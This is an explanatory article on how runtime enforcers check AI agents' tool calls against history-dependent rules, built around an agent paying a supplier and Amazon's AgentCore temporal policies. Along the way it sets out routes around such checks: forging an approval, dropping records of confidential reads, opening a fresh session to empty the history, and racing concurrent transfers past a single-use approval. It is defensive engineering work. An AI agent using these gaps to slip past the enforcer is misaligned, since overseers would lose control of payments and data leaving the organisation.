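# How runtime policy enforcement for AI agents depends on a complete and authentic event history

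## What is a history-dependent policy, and what does it read?

Runtime policy enforcement means checking each action of an AI agent against a set of rules just before it takes effect, and blocking the actions that break a rule. An agent is an AI model that acts by calling software functions, known as tools, that read a mailbox, query a database, send an email or move money. The enforcing software can apply some rules by checking only the current action, but for others it must consult a record of events from earlier in the run. A false or missing entry in that record can produce a wrong decision even when the rule is right and the software applies it correctly.

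Suppose a firm lets an agent pay its suppliers, and an employee asks it to pay the March invoice from Weber. The agent's language model only produces text, so separate software, the harness, runs it. The harness gives the model the request, recognises tool calls in its output (a tool's name with its arguments), passes them on and returns the results. The agent reads the inbox and finds an invoice for 600 euros, looks up past transactions and finds Weber's account number, and asks the finance manager, who approves a payment to Weber at 10:02. The agent then proposes the call that moves the money. Each request, tool result, approval or error is an event, and the time-ordered record of these events is the event history, or trace, which the harness usually writes. An enforcer reads this history and allows or blocks the payment call before it reaches the bank. A monitor may read the same history,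 but it only reports what it finds.

A stateless rule for this agent might block any transfer above 1,000 euros. The enforcer needs only the proposed call to apply it. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that most guardrails that ship with agents are stateless, including amount thresholds, lists of permitted tools and a prompt to the user before any deletion.

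The same paper gives an example where such rules fail. It compares two banking runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. Both runs consist of the same three calls: read the inbox, get the transactions, send money. Nothing in the final call shows whether the destination account came from the transaction lookup, as in the benign run, or only from the text of an email, as in the attacked run.

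A rule that checks earlier events can flag fewer harmless runs, but it can also miss more attacks. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded banking runs of the model GPT-4o under two rules. The first in effect flagged any payment, and the second flagged only payments to accounts absent from earlier account data. With the second rule, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, and the share of successful attacks flagged fell from 79.2% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but in a pool of 700 harmless runs from many models, the second rule cleared 75 that the first had flagged.

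A rule whose decision on the present action depends on earlier events is a history-dependent policy, also called a temporal policy. Four examples:

- The approval rule: a transfer needs an earlier approval for that payee.
- The confidentiality rule: after the agent has read a confidential file, it may send no message outside the organisation.
- The spending cap: the transfers within any 24 hours may not add up to more than a fixed total.
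- The single-use approval rule: each approval covers one transfer.

### Writing rules about the past

Researchers write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The basic operator is "once in the past", here written ONCE. As Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, defines it, ONCE A is true if A has held at least once so far, the present moment included. With p standing for any payee, the approval rule is:

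transfer(p) → ONCE approved(p)

and the confidentiality rule is:

send_outside → NOT ONCE read_confidential

The arrow means the enforcer may allow the action on the left only if the condition on the right is true. The enforcer has to find an event in the history to satisfy the approval rule, and find none to satisfy the confidentiality rule.

The other example rules need a little more:

- "Since": A SINCE B is true if B held at some earlier or present point and A has held at every point after that one, up to and including the present, which is the definition in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026).
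- Time windows: ONCE[0,24h] approved(p) counts only an approval from the last 24 hours.
- Counting: the enforcer counts the matching events in a window, or sums a value they carry, and compares the result with a limit.

Dogwood, the language in which Amazon's customers write such rules for agents, has operators for all of these, as AWS's *Temporal policies* sets out.

For the spending cap, the enforcer adds the proposed amount to the sum of the transfers in the window. The single-use rule takes more care. A first attempt might forbid a transfer if ONCE transfer(p) is true, but "once" includes the present, so the proposed transfer would block itself. The usual way out is to look for completed transfers, since the call under review has not completed yet:

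transfer(p) → (NOT paid(p)) SINCE approved(p)

The formula requires that someone approved the payee and that no payment to that payee has gone through since. This is slightly stricter than "each approval covers one transfer". If the manager approves two payments to Weber in a row, the formula allows only one, because there is no new approval after the first payment. To allow both payments, the enforcer would have to count approvals and payments and compare the totals.

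When a policy includes a time window, elapsed time alone can change the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues wrote short test logs for a rule that allows a data export only if consent was given less than 24 hours earlier. An export 12 hours after consent complied with the rule, but the same export after 48 hours violated it.

All these operators must refer to past events, because an enforcer has to decide on an action before it happens. By contrast, the rule language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can express rules about the future, such as that an agent which opens a file must later close it. Opening the file doesn't break this rule, so the enforcer can find a violation only when the agent tries to end the run with the file still open.

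### The enforcement loop

Kamath and colleagues built an enforcer called AGENT-C. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents another, called FORGE. The two enforcers differ considerably in their internal design, but both go through the same cycle for every call.

1. The agent proposes a call, and the enforcer holds it before it has any effect. FORGE does this with code inserted at the point where the harness hands calls to tools.
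2. The enforcer reads the history. FORGE first waits until its record has caught up with every event that may have influenced the call.
3. The enforcer evaluates the rules. AGENT-C treats the proposed call as if it were already the newest entry in the history, and tests whether the extended history still complies.
4. The enforcer allows or blocks the call. In FORGE a rule that denies overrides any rule that permits, and where no rule applies a preset default decides. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may try something else.
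5. The outcome joins the history. If the tool ran, AGENT-C adds the tool's output to the entry for that call.

The loop therefore both reads and writes the history, so an error that enters at step 5 is still there at step 2 of every later round.

What each history entry must contain depends on the rules. An AGENT-C event holds the tool's name, its input, relevant facts about the tool's state just before the call, and the output. One of the paper's customer-service rules can't be checked without the output of an earlier call, because the call's name isn't enough. Before the agent may open an order, it must have successfully looked up the user by email, and the user returned must own the order. Some facts, such as how a customer originally paid, may not be in the history, so AGENT-C fetches them from the tool's data.

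Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, the state before and after, and a label for how much to trust the origin. They found no real timestamps in any of the three attack benchmarks they examined, and no explicit approval in any of AgentDojo's 6,899 recorded runs of GPT-4o. When no approvals are recorded, a rule that requires approval before a transfer flags every transfer, which makes it equivalent to a stateless rule.

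### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every action before it runs is much older than AI agents. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the monitor: nobody can tamper with it, it always runs, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the second requirement "complete mediation", a term still in use. They concluded that a system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since permissions may have changed.

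Complete mediation means that every relevant action an agent takes must pass through the enforcer before it can take effect. One way to arrange this is a gateway, a component outside the agent that all its tool calls must pass through.

Anderson's 1972 monitor consults a table of users and permissions. An enforcer applying a history-dependent policy to an agent instead consults a record that grows with every step of the run, and much of that record comes from emails, web pages and tools the enforcer does not control. Protecting the enforcer's code is not enough if someone else can shape what it reads. Anderson also left user authentication and the protection of communications to other safeguards. Both matter more when the policy depends on an event history, because an approval in that history is valid only if it came from the person entitled to give it.

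### Complete, authentic and intact

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the record faithfully describes the events the policy uses. This condition has several parts, and a history can meet some but not others.

A history is complete if it contains every relevant event that happened. Which events are relevant depends on the rules. For the spending cap alone, a history of transfers is enough. A history is authentic if every event in it happened as described, at the stated time, and came from the stated source. If a history is both complete and authentic, it matches what happened on everything the rules depend on.

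Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. It does not ensure that the entries were true when written or that none are missing, so it cannot replace authenticity or completeness. In the payment run, suppose the harness misreads a sentence in an email as the manager's approval and records it as one. That entry is false even if nobody ever changes it. Or suppose the agent reads a confidential file through a channel that the harness does not record. Every existing entry is then true and unaltered, but the confidentiality rule still lets the next outside message through. Integrity matters because it preserves a good record. If the harness records everything correctly and someone later changes the payee in the approval from Weber to another name, the record loses both integrity and authenticity.

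The entries must also be in the right order. The result of the single-use rule depends on whether the payment came before or after the approval. Order is simple when one agent makes one call at a time, but when several agents work at once there may be no single meaningful order. Palumbo and colleagues therefore record which events happened before which others and may have influenced them. An agent's own events follow one another, a message precedes whatever its reader does next, and a tool call precedes its result. They treat events that no such chain connects as simultaneous. Rules with a time window also need correct clock times. If the history dates last week's approval to this morning, the approval passes a 24-hour limit that it should fail.

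Finally, each event must be in the right session, the group of events that an enforcer treats as one run. A manager's approval can be genuine, unaltered and correctly dated, and still wrongly satisfy a rule if it appears in the history of a different run. When Kekatos and colleagues put hundreds of separate attack recordings into one log, they tagged every event with its recording's number so that an approval in one recording could not satisfy the rule in another.

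Proposals for securing the record rely on hashes, digital signatures, and attestation. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. A digital signature is a value computed from a piece of data with a secret key, which only the key's holder can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Attestation is signed evidence of which software ran or what it did. In the remote form described in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, one system produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises it, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust that system.

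## How does a missing or false event change a decision?

A faulty history can lead an enforcer to wrongful permission, which means allowing an action that the true history forbids, or wrongful denial, which means blocking an action that the true history allows. In the payment run, if the harness fails to record the manager's 10:02 approval, the enforcer blocks a payment it should allow. If a confidential read goes unrecorded, as in the previous section, the enforcer lets out a message it should block. In both cases one event is missing. Which mistake results depends on how the rule uses that event, so the rule alone is enough to predict it.

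### The direction of the error

A condition is positive if adding events to the history can never make it false. ONCE approved(Weber) is positive because, after one approval, no further event can make it false. "The agent has read a confidential file" and "the transfers of the last 24 hours add up to at least 3,000" are also positive.

If the recorded history lacks some events but contains no false ones, a positive condition that is true on the record is also true in fact, because adding the lost events cannot make it false. The only possible mistake is that the condition is false on the record but true in fact. If the record instead contains every real event plus some forged ones, then by the same argument the only possible mistake is that a positive condition is true on the record but false in fact.

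The effect on the decision follows from the rule:

- If permission requires a positive condition, as in the approval rule, a missing event can cause only wrongful denial and a forged event only wrongful permission.
- If a positive condition triggers a prohibition, as in the confidentiality rule, a missing event can cause only wrongful permission and a forged event only wrongful denial.

A missing or false event does not always change the decision. If the agent read three confidential files and the harness lost two of the reads, the confidentiality rule still blocks the outside message because one read remains in the history. An attacker who deletes events must therefore delete every read to get around this rule, while forging a single approval is enough to get around the approval rule.

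Some operators make a rule depend on unrelated events. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer whose rules can use PREVIOUS, which is true if a property held at the preceding relevant event. If a rule permits a transfer only when PREVIOUS approved(p) is true, any event between the approval and the transfer makes the condition false. If the record of an unrelated email sent between them is lost, the enforcer could permit a transfer it would otherwise have denied. LEANGUARD lets rule writers restrict a rule to events that share a user, a conversation or a resource, so fewer events can affect it.

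### Five defects and four rules

Other defects combine a missing event with a false one. If someone changes the payee in an approval, the approval for the old payee is missing and the one for the new payee is forged. A backdated event is missing at its true time and false at the earlier time. An event recorded in the wrong session is missing from its own session and false in the other.

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define such defects for monitors that receive events over an unreliable channel. One of their examples is a Mars mission whose messages sometimes arrive out of order. Let x and y be single events, and u and v whatever comes before and after them:

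- Loss turns uxv into uv.
- Duplication turns uxv into uxxv.
- Corruption turns uxv into uyv.
- Reordering turns uxyv into uyxv.

The framework's notation can also describe a defect in reverse. The reverse of losing an event is inserting one, which is what a forger does. The framework is used to work out which properties are immune to which defects. For example, the approval rule is immune to duplication and to any reordering of past events, because one approval anywhere in the past is enough.

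The table below shows the mistake that each defect can cause under the four example rules. "Permission" and "denial" are short for wrongful permission and wrongful denial. Each session has its own history.

| Rule, and the event with the defect | Missing | Forged | Duplicated | Backdated | Filed under another session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule: an approval | Denial | Permission | No change | No change; denial if approvals expire | Denial in its own session, permission in the other |
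| Confidentiality rule: a confidential read | Permission | Denial | No change | No change | Permission in its own session, denial in the other |
| Spending cap: a transfer | Permission | Denial | Denial | Permission, if it leaves the time window too early | Permission in its own session, denial in the other |
| Single-use rule: an approval | Denial | Permission | Permission, if the copy comes after the payment | Denial, if it moves to before the last payment | Denial in its own session, permission in the other |
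| Single-use rule: a payment | Permission | Denial | Denial, if the copy comes after a new approval | Permission, if it moves to before the approval | Permission in its own session, denial in the other |

Dating an event too late has the opposite effect to backdating it. An expired approval looks still valid, and a transfer stays in the spending window too long. Recording a transfer under the wrong session doesn't affect a spending cap that totals an account's transfers across all sessions.

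An enforcer can assign events the wrong times even if every clock is right. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer for agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. One tool call often makes several facts true at once. If the enforcer treated each fact as a separate moment, every time window in the rules would shift without an error message. They therefore assign all the facts from one call the same time.

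### A rule with both signs

The single-use rule allows a transfer if nobody has paid the payee since the last approval. The rule is positive in approvals, because another approval can only help satisfy it, and negative in payments, because another payment can only break it. A missing approval can therefore block a transfer that should be allowed, while a missing payment can allow one that should be blocked.

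Suppose the manager approves one payment to Weber at 10:02, the agent makes it at 10:05, and the agent proposes a second payment at 10:20. The enforcer should block the second payment, but if the harness lost the record of the first, the enforcer finds an unused approval and allows the second. Now suppose the manager also gave a second approval at 10:15, which makes the 10:20 payment legitimate. If the harness lost the record of that approval, the enforcer wrongly blocks the payment. If it lost the records of both the 10:05 payment and the 10:15 approval, the two errors cancel and the enforcer correctly allows the payment, so a correct decision is only weak evidence that the record is correct.

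The payment may also be missing because it has not finished. After the agent sends the call and before the bank replies, the history holds no completed payment, so an identical second call would pass. Sankar and colleagues prevent this by recording a reservation before the tool runs. The approval then counts as used, and the reservation stays in place if the outcome remains unknown, for instance after a timeout. If the payment actually failed, the reservation blocks a legitimate retry, just as a forged payment event would. This design avoids paying twice, but it wrongly denies some calls.

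### One lost transfer under a spending cap

Suppose a cap blocks transfers once the recorded total for the last 24 hours reaches 3,000 euros, and the agent makes transfers of 1,000 euros each on one day. The harness loses the record of the second transfer.

| Proposed transfer | Recorded total, complete history | Decision | Recorded total, second transfer lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Allow | 0 | Allow |
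| Second | 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 | Allow |
| Third | 2,000 | Allow | 1,000 | Allow |
| Fourth | 3,000 | Block | 2,000 | Allow |
| Fifth | 3,000 | Block | 3,000 | Block |

With the complete history the agent moves 3,000 euros, and with the faulty one 4,000. The overshoot of 1,000 equals the value of the lost transfer. This holds in general because the real total is always the recorded total plus whatever the record lacks:

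real total = recorded total + lost value

The enforcer can hold only the recorded total at 3,000.

A cap written this way can allow overspending even when the history is perfect, if the amounts vary. At a recorded total of 2,900, it still allows a transfer of 1,000. A cap that adds the proposed amount before comparing, like the spending cap in the previous section, avoids this. If transfers are missing from the history, the agent can exceed that cap by at most their value, and does so by exactly that value if it uses up the whole recorded allowance.

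Regular losses let more money through. If the harness loses the records of a quarter of all transfers by value, the real total is 4,000 when the recorded total reaches 3,000. If it loses half, the real total is 6,000. If the harness never records transfers through one of the payment tools, those transfers have no limit.

Losing the record of a single transfer affects decisions for at most a day, because the transfer would then have left the 24-hour window anyway. But if the harness loses the record of a session's only confidential read, the confidentiality rule gives no protection for the rest of that session.

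### What an absent record counts as

Applying a rule to an empty history is a quick way to find its direction. With no events recorded, the approval rule and the single-use rule block every transfer. The confidentiality rule allows every message, and the spending cap allows spending up to the full limit.

Many enforcers deny by default, which means they block any action that no rule permits. This protects against a missing approval, because the rule that requires the approval does not apply without it and the enforcer blocks the action. It does not protect against a missing event that would have ruled the action out. Suppose a rule permits an agent to send outside messages as long as it has read nothing confidential. If the agent has read a confidential file but the history does not record it, the rule still permits the message, so the enforcer allows it and the default does not apply.

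Even when a rule is written as a denial, a missing record can make the enforcer block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one. FORGE, the enforcer by Palumbo and colleagues, treats any fact it cannot derive from its records as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption. One of their example rules denies unapproved calls to a protected service, so if the records lack an approval that was given, FORGE blocks a legitimate call. Another denies a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted input and secret data. If the records lack the secret data, FORGE allows the message and the secret gets out.

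Denial by default can block harmless tasks when approvals are scarce. Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with a policy that let agents read data but no approvals for changing anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The denials were correct under the policy because nobody had given those approvals, but an enforcer whose record had lost the approvals would have denied the same actions. A denial can also make later calls fail. In the medical tasks, LEANGUARD blocked patient registration, most later calls failed because the patient did not exist, and the agents completed only 0.3% of the harmless tasks.

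Choosing what a condition returns when the record it checks does not exist is therefore a security decision, and the designer of the rule language often makes it for everyone who writes rules. The framework by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues explicitly makes a condition false if it concerns an object with no recorded location or an obligation that never began. The enforcer does not stop with an error. In their example, a casualty's medical record may go only to approved systems, and the condition that the record is "outside its release domain" is false if the record does not exist yet.

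With this default, a rule that requires earlier authority blocks the action when the authority is absent, while a rule against records in the wrong place does not block the action when the record is absent. In their tests, an agent could therefore open a channel to a forbidden system while no protected record existed, then create the record. The tool for creating records skipped the location check, so no rule fired at either step. The default is safe only if the enforcer repeats the check when the record appears, so they changed the tool to make this happen.

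*VIGIL* (2026) presents a policy language for agent behaviour with a similar default for whole types of event. A condition is false if it uses a term that matches nothing the system can record. Suppose a firm forbids outside messages after a "payroll read", but its harness records no event of that type. The rule never blocks anything, so nobody has a reason to complain. If a rule instead requires approval before a transfer and the harness doesn't record approvals, it blocks every transfer, and people notice quickly.

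Mismatched names can have the same effect as a missing event. In the evacuation framework, one tool looked up authority by the partner organisation's name and another by the receiving system's domain. An authority recorded under one identifier could not be found under the other, so the enforcer refused all 33 harmless test runs. The hand-written attack test had not revealed the fault because it contained no authority to find.

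Sankar and colleagues use a stricter default for data fields. If a rule needs an order's status or an amount and the value is missing or malformed, LEANGUARD reports an error instead of "false", and it allows a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error. This matters for rules with a negation, because if a missing status counted as false, "the order is not cancelled" would be true. But the safeguard works only when the evaluator tries to read a value and fails. If a confidential read was never recorded in the history, NOT ONCE read_confidential evaluates to true without an error.

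### Auditing an incomplete log

An auditor who checks a log after the event can leave a question open, and Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, built a method on that. Earlier work on enforcing rules about time had assumed a log with a complete past. They instead give each basic statement, such as "C consented to this message", one of three values: true, false or unknown. A statement can be unknown for four reasons:

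- It needs human judgement.
- It concerns the future.
- The information is in another log.
- The log may lack moments from the past.

Their algorithm, reduce, takes a policy and a log. It replaces each statement in the policy with true or false if the log settles it, and leaves the other statements in place. For a rule of the form "every request must get an answer", it checks each request in the log and keeps the rule in force for requests that may turn up later. The part it cannot decide from the log is the residual policy. When more records arrive, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the residual policy alone.

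Consider a rule that when a person asks for her own records, the records department must answer as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The first log shows only that Alice asked for her medical record on day 3. The algorithm returns a residual policy, which contains a specific duty to answer Alice by day 33 and the general rule for any other request. A later log shows that Bob from the records department sent Alice a message on day 11. A person must now determine whether the message contained her medical record and whether it was infeasible to answer on days 3 and 7, the earlier days in the log. The new residual policy also allows for another answer before day 33, in case Bob's message was the wrong one, and for other days between 3 and 11 that may be added to the log later.

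Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always terminates. They also proved that the residual policy is true on any extension of the log exactly when the original policy is, and that the residual policy contains only statements that the log leaves unknown. They estimated how useful the algorithm would be on the 84 clauses of the US health privacy law HIPAA that govern disclosing information. Of the 881 basic statements in these clauses, 578 needed human judgement, but standard message formats would cut this to 176. With such formats, the algorithm could settle every statement in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. These are counts of statements in the text of the law, so they don't measure how often each clause would come up in a hospital. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) reports an implementation that ran fast enough on simulated logs to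 be practical.

The method also shows when a missing event proves a violation. In another example, A sends B a message about C's medication on day 7. The policy requires C's consent because B is not C's doctor, but the log contains none. The algorithm reports a violation if the log is complete up to the day of the audit, but reporting one would be a mistake if the log may have gaps, because a record of the consent may still be found.

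The same reasoning applies to the agent's payment and message rules. An approval in the log is enough to satisfy the approval rule, even if the log has gaps. Similarly, a confidential read in the log is enough to establish that a later outside message broke the confidentiality rule. If the log contains no approval or no confidential read, the result for that rule remains unknown until someone establishes that no events are missing. This reasoning assumes that the entries are true. Once a result changes from unknown to true or false, it cannot change again, so a forged approval would permanently satisfy the approval rule.

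Unlike an auditor, an enforcer must allow or block a call at once, even when the answer is "unknown". Garg and colleagues note that their algorithm can run as a monitor for rules without judgement calls or future duties, but only if it receives all the relevant past logs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) applies a similar three-way result to records of AI agents: a run complies with a policy, violates it, or cannot be decided from the record. The fields in the record determine which policies are decidable, and the paper proposes measuring a record's quality by the share of policies that are decidable. A harness that logs every approval but leaves out the payee would score badly. Its history would contain every event, but the approval rule would still be undecidable whenever an earlier approval might have been for someone else.

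## What history does Amazon's agent policy engine see, and who controls it?

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of cloud services for running AI agents, can enforce policies that depend on the history of earlier events. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents which events enter this history, which fields they carry and how the service groups them into sessions. Readers can therefore work out which rules the history supports and who can reset it.

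A policy engine attached to a gateway enforces the rules. Amazon launched it in 2025 with only stateless rules, written in a language called Cedar. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). In August, Amazon added temporal policies and open-sourced their language, Dogwood, which builds on Cedar. The interpreter first evaluates a rule's temporal condition against the event history and stores the result in a field of the request's context, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Cedar then decides as usual, allowing the request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

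The history covers only traffic through the gateway, so an action that goes around the gateway is not recorded. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), that traffic can include calls to tools, other agents and language models.

### Requests, responses and errors

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event:

- A request event, which the engine records for each call it authorises. It holds the call's arguments, known as inputs.
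- A response event, which the engine records when the tool returns successfully. It holds the inputs and the tool's outputs.
- An error event, which the engine records when a policy denies the call or the tool returns an error. It holds only the inputs.

Each event also includes the caller's identity, the gateway, a request ID and the session ID. A successful payment is recorded as a request and a response, and a denied payment as an error.

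When the engine evaluates a rule, it counts the call under review as a request already in the history. This suits a spending cap, because the total includes the proposed amount. But a rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one must check for responses rather than requests, like the single-use rule in the first section, because otherwise the proposed transfer would count as a recent one and block itself.

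Under AWS's documented definitions, an error event can mean either that the engine denied an action or that an allowed action failed. One of AWS's examples forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a balance lookup. The rule would therefore also block transfers after an allowed lookup failed because the bank's server was down.

The same definitions can also lead to a more expensive error, a duplicate payment. Suppose the bank pays Weber, but the payment tool times out and returns an error. The history then contains no response for that payment, so a single-use approval still looks unused and a retry pays Weber a second time. LEANGUARD avoids this by reserving the approval before the tool runs, as the previous section described.

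### One policy, clause by clause

AWS gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only after a matching approval. Its clauses are:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"SellShares", resource)` | Any caller may sell shares if the condition below holds. |
| `when temporal` | The condition concerns the session's event history. |
| `formerly within 1h` | A matching event must have occurred in the last hour. This is ONCE with a time window. |
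| `AgentCore::Action::"ApproveSale"::response` | The event must be a successful return from the approval tool. A call that only asked for approval does not count. |
| `eventResource: resource` | The approval must have gone through the same gateway as the sale. |
| `input.stock: context.input.stock` | The approval must name the same stock as the proposed sale. |
| `input.shares: context.input.shares` | It must also name the same number of shares. |
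| `output.approved: true` | The approval tool must have answered yes. |

The rule has to check the approval tool's output. If the tool returns normally whether the answer is yes or no, a refusal would otherwise satisfy the rule. The approval must also enter the history as a tool's output. If a manager approves the sale by phone, the engine has no record of this until a tool call brings the answer through the gateway.

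Under this policy, a sale doesn't use up the approval, so an agent approved to sell 100 shares could sell 100 shares repeatedly for an hour. AWS's single-use pattern has the same form as the single-use rule in the earlier sections. It requires that there has been no transfer response since the last approval response.

### Rules that read the wrong event

AWS's *Securing AI agents* post applies these patterns to a private-banking agent, but several of its printed policies do not do what the surrounding text describes. The $60,000 cap on trades adds up a cost field from requests for market prices, so it never counts a trade. Another rule is meant to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser. Its condition is reversed, so it permits trades only when there has been no contact in that time.

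The single-use approval policy in the same post differs from its description in two ways. It requires approval for trades of $25,000 or more but does not compare the approval with the trade, so approval for a $30,000 purchase would also cover a much larger one. Any completed trade also uses up the approval, so if an adviser approves a $30,000 trade and the agent first makes a $10,000 trade that needs no approval, the engine denies the $30,000 trade.

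The post's policies also fail to enforce all their conditions together. Most of them are separate permits for the same trading action, and under the documented semantics an action is allowed if at least one permit applies and no rule forbids it. A $15,000 trade satisfies the permit for small trades, so the agent can make it without first fetching a fresh price, even though another permit was written to require one. To make every condition binding, a customer would have to combine them in a single permit or write them as prohibitions.

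These mistakes are in a tutorial, so they are weak evidence about the engine itself. But a perfect history would not prevent any of them, and InfoQ notes that the automated reasoning tools that find errors in Cedar policies do not support temporal conditions. Customers can instead run a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions. In December 2026, Amazon previewed Greenlight, a service that uses a language model to draft agent policies. Before accepting a change, teams can see which recorded calls it would have blocked, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

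### Two transfers on one approval

AWS says the engine records a tool's response in the history "shortly after" the tool finishes. AWS therefore advises customers to wait for an approval's response before sending the transfer that depends on it. If they don't wait, the engine may not find the approval and may block a legitimate transfer.

The delay can also cause wrongful permission. AWS does not work through this case for its single-use policy, but it follows from the documented rules. Suppose the finance manager approves one payment to Weber and the agent sends two payment calls a second apart:

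| Time | What happens | Transfer responses since the approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | The engine records the approval's response | 0 | |
| 10:05:00 | The agent proposes the first transfer | 0 | Allow |
| 10:05:01 | The agent proposes the second transfer | 0 | Allow |
| 10:05:03 | The engine records the first transfer's response | 1 | |
| 10:05:04 | The engine records the second transfer's response | 2 | |
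| 10:05:10 | The agent proposes a third transfer | 2 | Block |

Both payments go through on one approval. Every event in the history is true, but the history is out of date when the engine makes the second decision. AgentCore handles only one authorisation request at a time in each session, but this does not prevent the second payment, because the engine has already decided on the first transfer when the second request arrives.

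Amazon described the same problem for spending caps when it released Dogwood. In the example InfoQ reports, an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero at each decision, and $6,000 leaves the account. If it adds up requests, the total reaches $6,000 at the third transfer, and the engine denies it. However, counting requests means that a transfer the engine allowed but the bank rejected still uses up part of the cap.

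The single-use policy cannot check requests instead of responses, because the proposed transfer would then block itself. A customer could add a second rule that counts transfer requests in the last minute, including the current one, and forbids the call if there is more than one. That would stop the second payment to Weber. It would also block the second of two separately approved payments made within a minute, and it would fail if the bank took longer than a minute to reply.

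### Tests that ran and tests that passed

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a deployment agent whose tests must pass before it may release new software. The example rule requires only that the agent called the test tool earlier in the session. If a request event satisfies the rule, the agent could deploy while the tests are still running.

The event definitions also suggest that checking for a response event is better but not sufficient. A response means that the tool returned successfully. A test tool that runs 200 tests and reports three failures has returned successfully, so the engine records a response. To require a pass, the rule must check an output field, as the share-sale policy does with `output.approved: true`. This works only if the tool declares such a field. Free text alone gives the rule no pass-or-fail value to compare.

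Even a rule that checks for a passing test run can accept an outdated one. Any matching event in the window satisfies "formerly", so a pass at 10:00 still counts after a failure at 10:20. A "since" condition can require that no failing run has followed the pass. The rule should also compare the code version the agent tested with the one it wants to deploy, if both tools take the version as an input.

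### Who chooses the session

The engine evaluates a temporal policy using only events from the current request's session. The customer's application makes up the session ID, a string of up to 128 letters, digits and hyphens, and sends it with the request. The application does not have to register the ID first. The first request with a new ID opens a new session with an empty history.

A request without an ID fails if the engine has a temporal policy. The *Securing AI agents* post describes AgentCore as generating a missing ID, but AWS rules this out in its documentation. If AgentCore did generate missing IDs, a caller could get an empty history just by leaving out the header.

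AWS warns that a session-based rate limit is "not a security control against a determined caller", because the caller can start a new session at will. Running totals also do not carry over between sessions, so if the supplier-payment agent had a cap of 3,000 euros per session, a caller who opened five sessions could move up to 15,000 euros.

AWS gives this warning for counts and totals, but the same reasoning applies to the confidentiality rule. A caller can read the confidential file under one session ID and send the outside message under another, and the second session's history will contain no read. AWS's healthcare example, which blocks external calls after an agent has read a patient's chart, has the same weakness. AWS presents the rule as protection even when someone manipulates the agent's prompts, but it stops working if someone moves the agent to a new session. The approval rule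 errs on the safe side in a new session, as it does with any empty history.

Customers must decide how much one session should cover. AWS recommends a new session ID for each conversation, which lets users reset their limits by starting a new conversation. For daily limits, it suggests a fixed ID per user. The spending cap then covers all of that user's conversations, but the record of a confidential read also carries over and could block messages in an unrelated task for the rest of the day. If every request gets a new ID, the engine has no history to evaluate.

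### The signed token

Whether the agent can change the session depends on how it reaches the gateway. An application that calls the gateway directly attaches the session ID to each request. In AWS's sample code, the ID is a constant in the program that runs the agent, so a model that only proposes tool calls cannot change it. An agent that can run its own code and use the gateway's credentials could presumably send a request with a new ID.

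Amazon offers stronger protection for agents hosted in AgentCore Runtime, its service for running agents. The session ID then travels in a signed token, called a Workload Access Token:

1. The user's application sends a request to the gateway with a session ID.
2. The gateway creates a token that contains the session ID and the identity of the original caller, and passes it to the Runtime with the request.
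3. When the agent calls a tool, the Runtime exchanges the token for a new one with the same session ID and caller, and attaches it to the call.
4. The gateway receives the call and evaluates it against the history of the original session.

The agent's code does not handle the session ID. According to AWS, a token is valid for 15 minutes, and callers and intermediaries cannot decode, forge or alter it. Instructions planted in an email therefore cannot make the agent's tool calls on this path count towards a new session. However, the application that sent the original request chose the ID and can choose another for its next request, so the token does not protect the session from the application or a user who controls it.

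### Shared and divided histories

The engine identifies a session by the session ID and the caller's authenticated identity, so two users who send the same ID get separate histories. This stops one user from using up another's allowance or relying on another's approval.

A gateway without authentication has no verified identity for callers, so everyone who sends the same ID shares one history. One caller's actions then count towards another's limits and can satisfy another's sequencing rules. AWS calls temporal policies on such gateways advisory only.

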